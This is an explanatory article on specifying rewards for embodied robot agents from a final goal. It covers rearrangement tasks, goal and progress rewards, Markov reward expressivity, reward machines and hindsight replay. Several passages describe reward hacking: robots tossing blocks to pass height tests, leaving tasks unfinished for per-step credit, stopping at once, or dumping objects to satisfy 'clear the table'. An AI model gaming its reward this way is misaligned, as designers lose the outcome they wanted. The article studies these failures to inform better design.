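# Specifying reward for embodied agents when only the final goal can be stated

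## What does it mean to give an embodied agent only a final goal?

An embodied agent is a robot or simulated body that senses and acts in a physical or virtual world. Engineers often train such agents by reinforcement learning, in which the agent acts, receives a number called the reward, and gradually learns by trial and error to collect more of it. For many useful jobs, the designer can describe how the world should look at the end but has no good way to say how much each movement along the way is worth. Specifying reward from a final goal means turning that description into the numbers that training needs.

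Suppose someone tells a one-armed robot with a camera to tidy a kitchen table. Five objects lie on it, and the person wants the plate, mug and fork in the dish rack, the box of cereal in the cupboard and the book on the shelf.

### State, action, policy and return

The state is the complete condition of the kitchen at one moment, including the position of every object, the angle of the cupboard door and the pose of the arm. An action is one command to the robot, such as a two-centimetre movement of the gripper. The policy is the rule, usually a neural network, that determines the robot's next action. It usually receives only observations, here camera images, rather than the full state. If the cereal box stands in front of the fork, the fork is part of the state but does not appear in the image. A rollout (textbooks also say "episode") is one attempt at the job, from the cluttered table until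 the robot stops or runs out of time.

At each step $t$ of a rollout the robot receives a reward $r_t$. The return is the sum of these rewards, usually with later ones discounted, which Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, writes in essence as

$$G = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

where the discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. A discount factor below 1 favours finishing sooner. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward of 1 that arrives after 15 steps adds 0.86 to the return, and after 17 steps it adds 0.84. Clearing a table takes many more steps than that. After 300 of them the same reward adds about 0.05.

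Training looks for the policy with the highest expected return, and nothing that leaves the rewards unchanged affects the result. If chipping a mug doesn't change the rewards, training does nothing to discourage it, even if the owner would hate to find the mug chipped. The reward matters only while the robot is learning. Afterwards, the robot can run the finished policy without receiving any reward.

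### The rearrangement task

The formal setting for jobs like this one is rearrangement, in which the agent has to bring a given physical environment into a specified goal state. *Rearrangement* (Batra, Chang and colleagues, 2020) proposed this as a standard task for research on embodied agents, with a definition broad enough to cover setting a table, loading a dishwasher and picking orders in a warehouse.

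The world in this framework consists of rigid parts, some of which connect at joints. Each part has a position (three numbers) and an orientation (three more), so the five table objects alone account for thirty numbers, and the state is the list of all such numbers for the whole kitchen. The task begins in a start state $s_0$. The designer then defines a goal set $S^*$, which contains every final state that would count as the task done. A convenient way to define it is through predicates, statements about a state that are either true or false. The kitchen needs five: in(plate, rack), in(mug, rack), in(fork, rack), in(cereal, cupboard) and on(book, shelf). The goal set is then

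$$S^* = \{\, s : P_1(s), \dots, P_5(s) \text{ are all true} \,\}.$$

This set is large because the plate can stand in any slot of the rack, the mug can face any direction, and the arm can come to rest anywhere.

The robot typically has no access to the goal set $S^*$ or to any state in it. It gets a goal specification $g = \phi(s_0, S^*)$, such as a photograph or a sentence, derived from the start state and the goal set. It must then reach a state in $S^*$ using only $g$ and its own sensors. Batra and colleagues include this restriction because a physical robot has noisy and partial perception and isn't given the true position of every object.

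*Retrospectives on the Embodied AI Workshop* (Deitke, Batra and colleagues, 2022) points out that the definition of rearrangement does not fix the environment, the actions available to the agent, or how the start and goal states are specified. The state does not include velocities or time, and Batra and colleagues take no position on which states the world passes through on the way to the goal. They exclude tasks involving liquids, cloth or cutting as too hard for now, so pouring coffee and making a bed are not rearrangement in their sense.

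One recommended score is the percentage of tests that the final state passes, provided the robot also passes a "do no harm" test on the rest of the scene. A robot that puts away everything in a kitchen except one book might score 80%, even though the kitchen is not yet in a state that satisfies the goal.

### Five ways of stating the goal

Batra and colleagues describe five forms that the specification $g$ can take. In each form, more than one final state can satisfy $g$, sometimes including states the designer would not accept.

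A geometric goal gives target coordinates for each object that has to move. It can specify only the position of the object's centre of mass, which leaves a mug free to lie on its side, or it can specify the object's complete position and orientation. Someone also has to choose a tolerance, since a book may be fine anywhere on a table while a flower has to go into a narrow vase. Batra and colleagues argue that crude tests often suffice because physical constraints limit how an object can pass them. If a cup must end up a few millimetres above the tabletop, and only a saucer could hold it there, a height test is enough to get the cup onto the saucer. But if there is also a thin book on the table, the cup might pass the test by resting on the book. Coordinates are also expensive to produce. *RoboTidy* (2025), a benchmark for household tidying, attributes the poor scaling of earlier benchmarks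 to the cost of annotating a goal for every object.

An image goal is a picture of the finished scene. It is easy to make and carries plenty of information about whatever is in view, but none about what is hidden. If the cupboard door is shut, the same photograph fits a kitchen with the cereal in the cupboard, in the bin or on the floor behind the camera. A video, or a carefully chosen set of camera positions, removes some of the ambiguity. Picture-like goals are still in use. In *Embodied Scene Rearrangement Planning*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) give the agent a top-down layout of a furnished room. The agent has to match this layout while seeing only from its own viewpoint, with pieces of furniture hiding one another. Their benchmark has over 5,400 pairs of scenes, and their baselines, which included a planner and two learned policies, struggled to complete the task efficiently.

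Language specifies a goal even less precisely. "Clear the table" works as an instruction between people, but a robot that drops all five objects on the floor has literally satisfied it. A longer sentence rules out some unwanted outcomes but not all of them. Even small words can be hard to check. A cup on a table and a clock on a wall stand in different geometric relations, and Batra and colleagues allow that a program checking for "on" may have to be a trained neural network. "Set the table for four" depends on knowing what belongs at a place setting, which the sentence doesn't specify.

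The designer can also let the robot experience the goal instead of describing it. The robot explores a tidy kitchen for a limited time and later has to restore it to that state. The room-rearrangement challenge that Deitke and colleagues review works this way. In a "walkthrough" phase, the agent explores a simulated room. The simulator then moves some objects and opens or closes others, and in the "unshuffle" phase the agent has to restore them. The robot can't tell from this experience alone which features of the room matter, such as whether the angle of a chair or a half-lowered blind is part of "tidy". Batra and colleagues suggest also showing it rooms that are not in the goal condition, so that it can tell important attributes from unimportant ones. Remembering the room is also hard. In 2022, the best two-phase entry scored about 15% on the challenge's strict metric, against about 24%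 for the best entry in an easier version where the agent saw the goal room and the shuffled room together at every step. The entries used different methods, so memory probably doesn't explain the whole difference.

Predicates are the most exact of the five, since a program can check each one. The remaining ambiguity is mostly in how the check is implemented. The test for in(plate, rack) might be a threshold on the plate's coordinates or the output of a neural classifier, and a plate balanced across the top of the rack could pass one and fail the other. Predicates may also name kinds of object instead of particular ones. In the experiments of *Neurosymbolic Embodied Agents* (2026), which tests household agents in two simulators, the goal contains only object classes and relations, so a goal about a mug in the rack would not specify which mug. A predicate goal can also leave most of the room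 unspecified. Agia (2021) notes in *Contextual Graph Representations for Task-driven 3D Perception and Planning* that it may constrain only some properties of some objects. Batra and colleagues consider predicates unnatural for people to use but useful for machines, and expect other kinds of goal to be converted into them.

Some newer tasks give the agent even less information, so it must work out much of the goal set itself. *Audio-Visual Rearrangement* (2026) describes a line of work in which the agent must infer where objects belong from common sense or the user's preferences.

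### Why designers can state the end and not the steps

Five objects can be moved off a table one at a time in 120 different orders, not counting the choice of grasps and arm paths. Most of those orders are fine. A script that specifies one of them will be wrong once the mug is somewhere else, but the five predicates will stay the same. Agia similarly argues that step-by-step instructions for cleaning a room are impractical because the task is so long, and insufficient when the environment changes.

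Designers can sometimes show the robot what to do instead. But Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, observe that people can recognise good behaviour they could not demonstrate, for instance on a robot with many joints and a very non-human body. They also give cleaning a table as an example of a job with no obvious reward function, because the reward has to be computed from the robot's sensors. Eysenbach (2021), in *Recursive Classification*, adds the examples of judging whether a room is clean and whether a door is sufficiently shut. So it is often a little optimistic to assume that the designer can state the final goal, since people recognise a tidy table more reliably than they can write tests for one.

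Checking whether a goal has been reached is easier in simulation than on hardware, because a simulator already holds every object's coordinates. *Support-Constrained RL Enables Real-World Policy Improvement without Real-World Experience* (2026) uses tests such as whether a cup is at a height of at least 0.20 metres, or whether a plate is inside the rack slot with the desired position and orientation. The same test serves as both the main reward and the criterion of success. In a real kitchen, the coordinates aren't given. Batra and colleagues call automatic evaluation there a huge technical challenge for all but trivial tasks, since it requires tracking arbitrary objects while they touch and hide one another, and Eysenbach notes that it may take many extra sensors.

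Researchers therefore use substitutes, and *SLOPE* (2026) names two common ones: a classifier that estimates success from camera images, or a person who watches and marks each attempt. Its own robot experiments used a person. *PAKT* (2026), which trains robots on assembly tasks such as inserting a peg, uses a classifier and gives a reward of 1 whenever the classifier's score exceeds 0.85. The reward then depends on how the classifier scores the scene's appearance, which usually but not necessarily reflects where the peg is.

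### Goal reward, progress reward and proxy reward

A goal reward is 1 when the world is in the goal set and 0 otherwise. A robot that must put away five objects gets no reward for putting away only four. Such a reward is sparse, meaning almost every step of a typical early rollout yields zero. *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions* (2025) describes sparse reward as the typical case in training on physical robots.

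A progress reward, also called a dense or shaped reward, rewards the robot for getting nearer the goal, say 0.2 for each object put away, or a small amount for every centimetre the mug moves towards the rack. Its advantage is faster learning. *Event2Reward* (2026) trains a model to score progress. In one of its real-robot experiments, the robot met the success criterion after 15 minutes with the learned reward and after about 45 with sparse reward alone. Each method was run only once, so the threefold difference is a rough figure.

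A proxy reward is whatever reward the agent trains on, as distinct from what the designer wants, so the term covers both goal rewards and progress rewards. A goal reward is a poor proxy if its predicates omit something the owner cares about, and a progress reward can be a good one if the designer chooses it well. Reward hacking occurs when the agent raises the proxy reward in a way that does not serve, or harms, what the designer wants.

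### Rearrangement and open-ended environments

Success tests for rearrangement tasks are manageable to write because success depends on where objects are and whether they are open or shut, so a few predicates cover many tasks. An open-ended environment has possible tasks that are too many or too varied for anyone to program a success test for each. A common example in research is Minecraft, a video game in which players gather materials and build things in a very large landscape.

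Murphy considers the instruction "shear the sheep to obtain wool". An agent's trainers may have no access to the game's underlying state, and even if they did, a single state might not show whether the agent had followed the instruction. Wool in the inventory is not enough, because killing a sheep also yields wool. The instruction specifies how to obtain the wool, so a test has to examine a stretch of the rollout and not only its end.

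## What does a goal reward say that the goal itself does not?

Getting wool without killing the sheep is a demand on the whole rollout. Tidying the kitchen table is only a demand on the final state, so one might expect the goal set to settle the reward completely. It doesn't. *DISCOVER* (2025), a method for training agents on sparse rewards, uses a fairly typical definition:

$$r(s,a;g) = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } d(s,g) \le \epsilon \\ -1 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

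Here $d$ measures the distance between the present state and the goal $g$, and $\epsilon$ is a tolerance. The rollout has a maximum length and ends early if the agent reaches the goal. The designer chooses the distance measure, the tolerance, the penalty for each step and the early ending, and another designer with the same goal could choose differently.

### Reaching the goal or staying there

Suppose the robot only has to put the mug in the rack, and it could learn either of two routes. The careless route gets the mug into the rack after 50 steps, but the mug is badly balanced and topples out 10 steps later. The careful route takes 70 steps, and the mug stays in the rack. A rollout lasts at most 200 steps, and the discount factor is 0.99.

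| Reward | Careless route | Careful route |
|---|---|---|
| 1 at first contact with the goal, then the rollout ends | 0.605 | 0.495 |
| 1 for every step spent in the goal set | 5.8 | 36.1 |
| 1 if the mug is in the rack when the 200 steps are up (undiscounted) | 0 | 1 |

If the rollout ends at first contact, the mug topples too late to affect the reward, so training favours the careless route. Rewarding every step at which the rack is tidy makes training favour the careful route instead, but it also removes any reason to finish. A robot with a "stop" command would never use it, because each further step earns another reward of 1. Rewarding only the final state is closest to the definition of rearrangement, but the robot can then do nothing for the first 130 steps without losing any reward.

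In *Revisiting Sparse Rewards for Goal-Reaching Reinforcement Learning*, Vasan, Wang and colleagues (2024) compared rewards of this kind on a simulated two-joint arm that had to move its fingertip into a target and keep it there. The first reward gave +1 for every step the fingertip was inside the target during a 1,000-step rollout. The second added a penalty for distance from the target. The third gave −1 for every step and ended the rollout once the fingertip was in the target and almost at rest. They trained 30 policies with each reward.

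The policies trained with a penalty for each step learned more slowly. Once trained, they reached the target about three times as fast on the easy version and twice as fast on the hard one. They also stayed inside it for longer, although they were not rewarded for staying. An ideal learner rewarded for each step inside the target would have stayed there too, so the gap probably reflects how learning went more than what each reward specifies. Part of the gap may also come from the requirement to be almost at rest, which is an addition to the goal and which the policies trained on the other two rewards struggled to meet.

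### Haste

Now suppose the mug stays in the rack once it gets there by either route, but the careless route sometimes smashes it on the way. If that route succeeds with probability $p$, its expected return under the first-contact reward is $0.605p$, which is higher than 0.495 whenever $p$ is above 0.82. Training therefore favours saving 20 steps even if this breaks the mug in up to 18% of attempts, a trade-off that the stated goal does not include. Raising the discount factor to 0.999 lowers that figure to about 2%, and no factor below 1 lowers it to zero.

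*A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning* (Alur, Bansal and colleagues, 2021) proves a general version of this for the simplest goal, eventually reaching some state. In its example, the agent can take a shortcut that usually reaches the goal at once, but if the shortcut fails, the agent never arrives. It can instead move to a waiting state, from which it is certain to arrive, though perhaps after a very long time. Waiting is the better policy if the aim is to arrive eventually. But for any discounted reward the designer picks, there are transition probabilities under which the shortcut has the higher return or the reward fails in some other way. For example, with a reward of 1 for arriving and a discount factor of 0.99, a shortcut that works 90% of the time has an expected return of about 0.9, while a certain route with a 1% chance of arriving at each step has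 one of about 0.5. The proof also covers rewards that depend on the entire history. It assumes that the designer fixes the reward without knowing the transition probabilities, which is the usual situation in reinforcement learning.

Sometimes the designer does want speed. *Dense Dynamics-Aware Reward Synthesis* (2024) uses discounting to encourage the agent to reach the goal set in as few steps as possible. If actions have predictable effects, one can calculate the number of remaining steps from the expected return.

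A step penalty is the other common way to encourage speed. Subtracting 0.01 per step from the first-contact reward, with the discount factor still 0.99, lowers the return of the 50-step route from 0.605 to 0.21 and that of the careful 70-step route from 0.495 to −0.01. If the robot has any way to end the rollout at once, training will favour that over careful tidying, because ending immediately returns zero.

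The arm in Vasan and colleagues' setup can't avoid step penalties by running out of time. When time runs out, the arm moves to a new starting position, but the target stays the same and the penalties keep accumulating, with an extra penalty for the time the reset takes. With a limit of 100 steps and a reset penalty of 20, an arm that times out three times and then succeeds in 25 steps has a return of −385.

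Batra and colleagues report time and energy separately from their main score for rearrangement, because any formula that combines them depends on somebody's view of their relative importance. Readers of a benchmark can make that judgement themselves, but standard reinforcement learning requires a single number, so the designer has to make it before training starts.

### Partial credit

Suppose a robot puts each of the five objects away correctly with probability 0.9, independently of the others. On average it puts 90% of the objects away correctly, but it gets all five right only $0.9^5 \approx 59\%$ of the time, so its undiscounted goal reward averages 0.59. A second robot fails to start in 30% of its attempts and otherwise does everything perfectly, so it scores 70% on both measures. The second robot therefore earns a higher average goal reward, even though it puts fewer objects away correctly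 on average.

The five predicates don't determine which robot is better. A householder who can easily put away a stray fork would presumably choose the 90% robot. A hospital packing surgical kits, where one missing instrument makes the kit useless, would choose the other.

Partial credit can also reward a robot for leaving the task unfinished if the rollout ends on success, even though each design choice is reasonable alone. Suppose the robot receives 0.2 per step for each object in place, and the rollout ends when all five are in place. With four in place and 100 steps left, placing the last object earns 1 and ends the rollout, while leaving it on the table earns 0.8 per step, or 80 in total before discounting.

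Batra and colleagues recommend using the completion percentage to give partial credit in evaluation. They considered averaging the distances between objects and their targets, but decided against it. An average can rank a robot that has put nothing away above one that has put away almost everything. Suppose one robot puts four of five objects exactly where they belong and leaves the fifth, a book, three metres away. Another leaves every object 30 centimetres from its target, with the plate next to the rack and the book next to the shelf. The average error is 60 centimetres for the first robot and 30 for the second. If each object has to be within a few centimetres of its target to count, the first robot scores 80% and the second scores 0%.

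They argue that one or two badly misplaced objects shouldn't ruin the score, and that thresholds let each object have its own tolerance. But thresholds ignore how close a miss was, so a fork one centimetre outside the rack scores the same as a fork in the bin. The percentage also gives every test equal weight, even if the owner cares about some more than others.

### Tolerance

The tolerance a designer picks gives the reward its own goal set, which may differ from the one the designer had in mind. If a vase has a neck four centimetres across, a tolerance of three centimetres from the centre also accepts a flower propped against the outside. A single distance computed over the whole scene is even looser. With five objects and a total Euclidean tolerance of 10 centimetres, every object can be almost 4.5 centimetres off, or one can be off by the full 10 while the rest are exact. Tightening the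 tolerance excludes some of these states but makes success harder to reach by chance. An object that lands at random on a table of one square metre has about a 3% chance of being within 10 centimetres of a given point well inside the edge, and about a 0.1% chance of being within 2 centimetres.

A loose test is sometimes enough because physics rules out the wrong outcomes, as with the cup that only a saucer could hold at the right height. Batra and colleagues also give the example of a key that has to go into a lock. The test need not specify the key's orientation, because the key's centre of mass can only reach the right place if the key is the right way round. They make a similar point about a tower of blocks, where each block only has to reach a target height. The upper blocks can't reach theirs unless the lower ones already form a stable tower, so passing the height tests requires stacking.

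This fails once there is another way to pass. If the blocks are five centimetres tall, the centre of the fifth has to be at 22.5 centimetres. A block on top of a 20-centimetre cereal box is also at that height, as is one that the gripper is holding there. Since the state in this framework doesn't include velocity, a block that the robot has tossed also passes for an instant. That is harmless if the test runs once, after everything has settled, but a reward that ends the rollout as soon as the test passes would encourage tossing.

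### Goals that no reward on states can express

Better choices of reward would fix many of these problems, but for some tasks no Markov reward works. A Markov reward depends only on the latest step (the state, the action and the next state). The goal rewards and step costs above are all Markov. Richard Sutton's "reward hypothesis" holds that everything people mean by goals amounts to maximising the expected sum of some reward. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) made this precise by asking whether, for any world and any set of acceptable policies, some Markov reward gives every acceptable policy the highest return and every other policy less. They proved that in some cases no such reward exists, and that Markov rewards also fail to express some tasks stated as a ranking of policies or of rollouts.

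Their smallest interesting example has two states and two actions, and a policy is acceptable if it uses each action in exactly one state. For example, a kitchen robot might visit the left seat and then the right, laying a red or a blue napkin at each. The owner wants one napkin of each colour and doesn't mind which goes where. The state records only which seat the robot is at.

Let $L_{red}$ and $L_{blue}$ be what choosing red or blue at the left seat contributes to the return, and let $R_{red}$ and $R_{blue}$ be the same for the right seat. The acceptable policies have returns $L_{red} + R_{blue}$ and $L_{blue} + R_{red}$, and the unacceptable ones have returns $L_{red} + R_{red}$ and $L_{blue} + R_{blue}$. Each pair adds up to the same total, so the two acceptable policies can't both have higher returns than the two unacceptable ones. Discounting only rescales the $R$ terms, so it doesn't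 change this result. In another, more natural case from Abel and colleagues, the state is the agent's position on a grid, and no Markov reward expresses "always move in the same direction".

They then drew random sets of acceptable policies in small worlds, mostly with four states and three actions, and found some inexpressible tasks in nearly every setting they tried. The share of expressible tasks fell as the acceptable policies became less alike. Random sets of policies don't much resemble the tasks people give robots, so this is weak evidence about how often a designer would run into the problem. If the world is finite and the designer knows it completely, their algorithm can find a suitable reward or determine that none exists in polynomial time.

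Another of their theorems, which may matter more for household robots, shows that a task can be expressible in each of several worlds separately even though no single reward expresses it in all of them. Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, informally restate the 2021 paper's main result as the claim that every finite world has an inexpressible task. That claim is stronger than what the 2021 paper proved, and it is false for a world with only one state.

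Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out which goals a Markov reward can express. They treat a goal as a set of preferences between histories, or between gambles over histories, where a history is a sequence of observations and actions. A Markov reward can represent the preferences if and only if they satisfy five axioms. Four are the standard von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms of decision theory:

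- Completeness: any two gambles are comparable, even if the verdict is indifference.
- Transitivity: preferences don't run in circles.
- Independence: mixing two gambles with the same third one, in the same proportion, doesn't change which is better.
- Continuity: if A is better than B and B is better than C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.

The fifth axiom, which they call temporal γ-indifference, is about time. If the same step $t$ comes before two different histories, it multiplies the difference in their value by a factor $\gamma(t)$ between 0 and 1, and this factor depends on nothing but the step. The value $u$ of a history then obeys

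$$u(t \cdot h) = r(t) + \gamma(t)\,u(h)$$

where $t \cdot h$ is the step $t$ followed by the history $h$. The discount can vary from step to step, so this is more general than the fixed factor used so far. The napkin task violates the fifth axiom. After a red napkin on the left, blue is better on the right, and after a blue one, red is better. No factor between 0 and 1 can reverse a preference.

Goals with a hard limit can violate independence instead. Suppose the owner wants as many objects put away as possible, provided that the chance of breaking a plate is at most 1%. Plan A puts away three objects and never breaks anything. Plan B puts away all five but breaks a plate 2% of the time, which exceeds the limit, so A is better. Now suppose a coin toss decides whether the robot acts at all. Plan A then averages 1.5 objects. Plan B averages 2.5 and breaks a plate 1% of the time, which is within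 the limit, so B is better. The coin toss reverses the ranking, which independence forbids. More memory wouldn't help, because maximising any expected value requires independence.

How much this matters depends on whether one thinks such goals are reasonable. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that accepting the reward hypothesis means giving up goals whose values can't be compared or put on a common scale. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) identifies multi-objective, risk-sensitive and "modal" tasks as difficult for Markovian rewards. Modal tasks concern what the agent could do as well as what it does.

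### Giving the reward a memory

The napkin problem disappears if the state includes the napkins already on the table. In rearrangement tasks it normally does, because the state lists the position of every object. The problem remains for goals that depend on events the current state doesn't record, such as how the agent got its wool.

One remedy is to let the reward depend on the whole history. Bowling and colleagues show that the four standard axioms are then enough to define a reward, which for each step is the amount by which that step raises the value of the history so far. But this requires a complete record, and Abel and colleagues doubt that such rewards are a reasonable target for learning, because the number of possible histories grows exponentially with their length. With ten possible observation–action pairs per step, there are $10^{20}$ histories of 20 steps.

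A reward machine stores only the history the task needs. It has a finite set of internal states, rules for moving between them, and rewards attached to the moves. Its inputs are labels, which are predicates that currently hold in the world. For the napkins, the machine starts in a state "none laid", moves to "red laid" or "blue laid" once the left seat has its napkin, and gives a reward of 1 if the napkin at the right seat has the other colour. As *RM-VLM* (2026) explains, a reward that depends on history becomes Markov when the state of the world and the state of the machine are combined into one state. There are at most six combinations here, which ordinary learning algorithms can handle.

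Linear temporal logic is a more compact way to write such tasks. It adds operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until" to ordinary true-or-false statements. If $k$ means that the agent has killed the sheep and $w$ that it has wool, then

$$\neg k \;\;\mathcal{U}\;\; (w \wedge \neg k)$$

says that the agent doesn't kill the sheep before it has wool, and still hasn't at the moment it gets it. Something still has to detect $k$ and $w$, and the logic doesn't help with that.

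*Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* (2024) gives an example of a goal that requires a reward with memory. A car should visit a petrol station exactly once and then drive on forever, and its score is the long-run average reward per step. A run that visits the station once and a run that never visits it both settle into driving forever, so a memoryless reward gives them the same average. A reward machine with three states, for no visits, one visit and more than one, can separate them by giving a reward of 1 per step only while the count is one. The paper proves that every goal in linear temporal logic has a reward machine for which the best policies by long-run average are also the best for the goal.

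Using the long-run average reward also removes the incentive to hurry that discounting creates. Alur and colleagues prove that, with this score, a reward machine does preserve the goal of eventually reaching a state. But any finite delay leaves the average unchanged, which is too lenient for most practical purposes. A robot that tidies the table at step 50 scores the same as one that does so at step five million. In addition, no algorithm can guarantee a nearly optimal policy for such goals in general after a bounded amount of experience. The guarantee is possible only in the limit, as experience grows without bound.

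Designers who care about timing can state it explicitly. *About Time* (2025) adds timing and penalties for delay to reward machines, and its example is a taxi that must pick up a passenger and deliver her while moving slowly.

Subramani, Williams and colleagues (2023), in *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning*, compared 17 ways of stating an objective and found that reward machines, temporal logic and long-run average rewards can each express a task that the other two can't. (Their reward machines use discounted returns, so this result is consistent with the translation from temporal logic above.) A few very general formalisms can express everything that the less general ones below them can, but they suspect that none of these is practical to optimise. They also note that many methods for learning a reward from people score each step on its own,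 and so assume that a Markov reward can express the task.

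## Can an agent learn from a goal it almost never reaches?

A reward can express the goal correctly and still be useless for training. Reinforcement learning improves a policy by making actions more likely when they led to higher returns than usual. If the robot never gets all five objects off the kitchen table, every rollout has a goal reward of 0, so there is no difference to learn from. Subtracting 1 for every step doesn't help, because all the rollouts that run out of time then have the same negative return. The reward starts to guide training only after the first success, which has to happen by accident. Researchers call this the exploration problem.

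### How rare an accidental success can be

In *A Single Goal is All You Need*, Liu, Tang and Eysenbach (2024) gave a simulated robot arm three tasks: putting a lid on a box, moving a block from one bin to another, and fitting a peg into a hole. A policy that chose random actions never succeeded in 75 million steps (600,000 rollouts) on each task, so its true chance of success is probably below 1 in 200,000 per rollout. Success is even rarer when a task has several parts. If a random rollout had a one in a thousand chance of putting away each of five objects, independently of the others, it would put away all five about once in $10^{15}$ attempts.

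A common response is to add a reward for novelty, so that the agent seeks out states it hasn't seen. In *Hindsight Experience Replay*, Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues (2017) argue that this doesn't help when there are too many states. In their example, the agent faces a row of switches, flips one per step, and has to match a random target pattern. Forty switches have about a trillion settings, and a standard learning algorithm solved the puzzle only up to 13. In *Hyperspherical Contrastive Representations Unlock Planning and Exploration*, Park, Son and colleagues (2026) report a similar failure on a more physical task. Agents with well-known curiosity rewards tried for a billion steps to stack eight cubes in simulation and never produced the finished tower.

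An agent can also learn to do nothing. In *GRIDTOPIX*, Jain, Liu and colleagues (2021) trained an agent to walk to a given point in simulated homes, with no reward for progress. It learned to issue the "stop" command as its first action. Their kind of reward allows a penalty for each step, which makes stopping immediately more likely.

### Hindsight experience replay

Andrychowicz and colleagues' method lets an agent learn from failed attempts by treating the outcome it reached as if it had been the goal. For example, a hockey player who shoots to the right of the net still learns how to hit a net placed further to the right.

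The policy and the value estimate $Q(s,a,g)$ both take the goal as an input, so the same networks can serve many goals. $Q(s,a,g)$ is the return the agent expects after action $a$ in state $s$ when the goal is $g$. During a rollout, the algorithm stores each step in a memory called the replay buffer, together with the goal and the reward. After the rollout, it stores the same steps again, replacing the original goal with one the rollout did achieve and recomputing the rewards. Training then draws random steps from the buffer.

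Suppose a robot has to push a mug 60 cm along a counter, with a tolerance of 5 cm. It runs out of time after four actions, with the mug at 25 cm. After each action, the robot receives a reward of 0 if the mug is at the goal and −1 otherwise.

| Action | Mug afterwards | Reward, goal 60 cm | Reward, goal 25 cm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach for the mug | 0 cm | −1 | −1 |
| First push | 10 cm | −1 | −1 |
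| Second push | 25 cm | −1 | 0 |
| Withdraw the arm | 25 cm | −1 | 0 |

The usual update sets the value of an action to its reward plus the discounted value of the best next action. With a discount factor of 0.98, as in the original experiments, the values for the 25 cm goal settle at 0 for the second push, −1 for the first push and −1.98 for reaching, so actions closer to the goal have higher values. The values for the 60 cm goal drift towards −50, the value of never succeeding. But the same network estimates the values for both goals, so what it learns about pushing a mug to 25 cm carries over in part to 40 cm, and eventually to 60 cm. The relabelled goals also get harder as the robot improves, because its failed rollouts end in places that are harder to reach.

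Relabelling is valid because the goal affects which actions the robot chooses but not what those actions do to the mug. The learning algorithm must be "off-policy", meaning it can learn from actions chosen for another purpose.

On the switch puzzle, hindsight replay raised the number of switches the agent could handle from 13 to at least 50. Andrychowicz and colleagues also trained a simulated arm to push a box, to slide a puck to a target beyond its reach, and to lift a box to a point in the air. The arm learned all three tasks almost perfectly with hindsight replay and none without it. For the sliding task, this required relabelling each step with several positions that the puck reached later in the same rollout. Hindsight replay helped even when only one goal mattered, but training on many goals was faster. Rewards based on the distance to the target did worse than the sparse reward. None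 of the distance-based rewards they tried solved any of the tasks, and in some runs the arm learned not to touch the box at all. They then moved the lifting policy to a physical robot, where it succeeded in 2 of 5 trials, and in 5 of 5 after they retrained it with noise in the box's position.

For the lifting task, half of the training rollouts began with the box already in the gripper. Researchers training an arm to stack Lego bricks used a similar head start. *Overcoming Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Demonstrations* (2017) repeated the three tasks without the head start, and hindsight replay then always failed on one of them, presumably the lifting task. Andrychowicz and colleagues later found that the head start was unnecessary if some training goals were on the table and some in the air.

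The choice of goals matters because the method requires a predicate $f_g(s)$ that tests any goal $g$ in any state $s$, and a mapping $m$ that finds, for any state, a goal which that state satisfies, so that $f_{m(s)}(s)$ is true. If a goal is a position for the box, $m(s)$ is the box's current position. If goals are sentences, something has to supply a true description of whatever happened, such as "the mug is next to the sink". For the Minecraft instruction to shear a sheep, the mapping would need the whole rollout rather than a single state.

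The substitute goals also have to be informative. If the mug never moves, the substitute goal is its starting position, so every action gets the top reward and the robot learns nothing about pushing. The kitchen task has the same problem if the only goals are combinations of the five predicates, because a rollout that puts nothing away satisfies only the empty combination, which was true from the start.

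### Learning distance in time

Contrastive reinforcement learning, the method behind Liu and colleagues' experiment, drops the success test as well. Its critic, the part of the agent that rates actions, is a product of two learned vectors:

$$f(s,a,g) = \phi(s,a)^\top \psi(g)$$

One network turns the current state and action into the vector $\phi(s,a)$, and another turns a possible future state into $\psi(g)$. To train them, the algorithm forms a true pair from a step in the replay buffer and a state that came later in the same rollout. The gap between them is random, with an average of 100 steps if the discount factor is 0.99. The algorithm forms false pairs by combining the step with future states that belong to other steps. It then trains the critic to score the true pair above the false ones, using only the order of events in each rollout to label the pairs.

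A perfectly trained critic equals

$$f(s,a,g) = \log p(g \mid s,a) - \log p(g)$$

up to terms that don't depend on the action. Here $p(g \mid s,a)$ is the probability of drawing $g$ as the later state after taking action $a$ in state $s$, and $p(g)$ is how often $g$ comes up as a later state overall. Suppose gripping the mug leads to "mug in rack" with probability 2%, and nudging it does so with probability 0.5%. The critic then scores gripping higher by $\log 4$, or about 1.4, however rare the goal is overall. The policy learns to choose the action with the highest score.

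The critic gives a high score when the goal tends to follow soon, so it works as a measure of distance in time, which can differ a lot from distance in space. A mug behind a closed cupboard door may be 10 cm from the rack, but the robot needs many steps to open the door and get the mug out. A designer who based the reward on distance in centimetres would have to anticipate the door.

This objective corresponds to a reward, although nobody computes one during training and researchers often describe the approach as learning without rewards. Liu and colleagues show that, with discrete states, the objective is equivalent to a discounted reward of 1 for every step spent in the goal state, so it favours staying at the goal as well as reaching it.

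### One hard goal from the start

Earlier work with this method trained on a range of easy and hard goals that a person had to choose. Liu and colleagues removed the easy ones and gave the agent a single observation of the finished task, which it tried to reach in every rollout. They left the rest of the algorithm unchanged, so updates still trained the policy to reach other states that earlier rollouts had visited. They expected this to fail because the critic has no true pairs containing the goal until the agent reaches it, so its scores for that goal should be meaningless, and because nothing in the algorithm explicitly encourages exploration.

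They ran each task five times. The fourth task was steering a point through a spiral maze.

| Task | Successes by a random policy | Average rollouts to first success, single goal |
|---|---|---|
| Lid on box | 0 in 600,000 rollouts | 3,197 |
| Block to other bin | 0 in 600,000 | 9,329 |
| Peg in hole | 0 in 600,000 | 15,895 |
| Spiral maze | 0 in 400,000 | 11,724 |

Long before it succeeded, the arm learned to move its hand, then to nudge the object, then to lift and carry it. On all four tasks, the single hard goal led to considerably higher success rates than the human-chosen mixture of easy, medium and hard goals.

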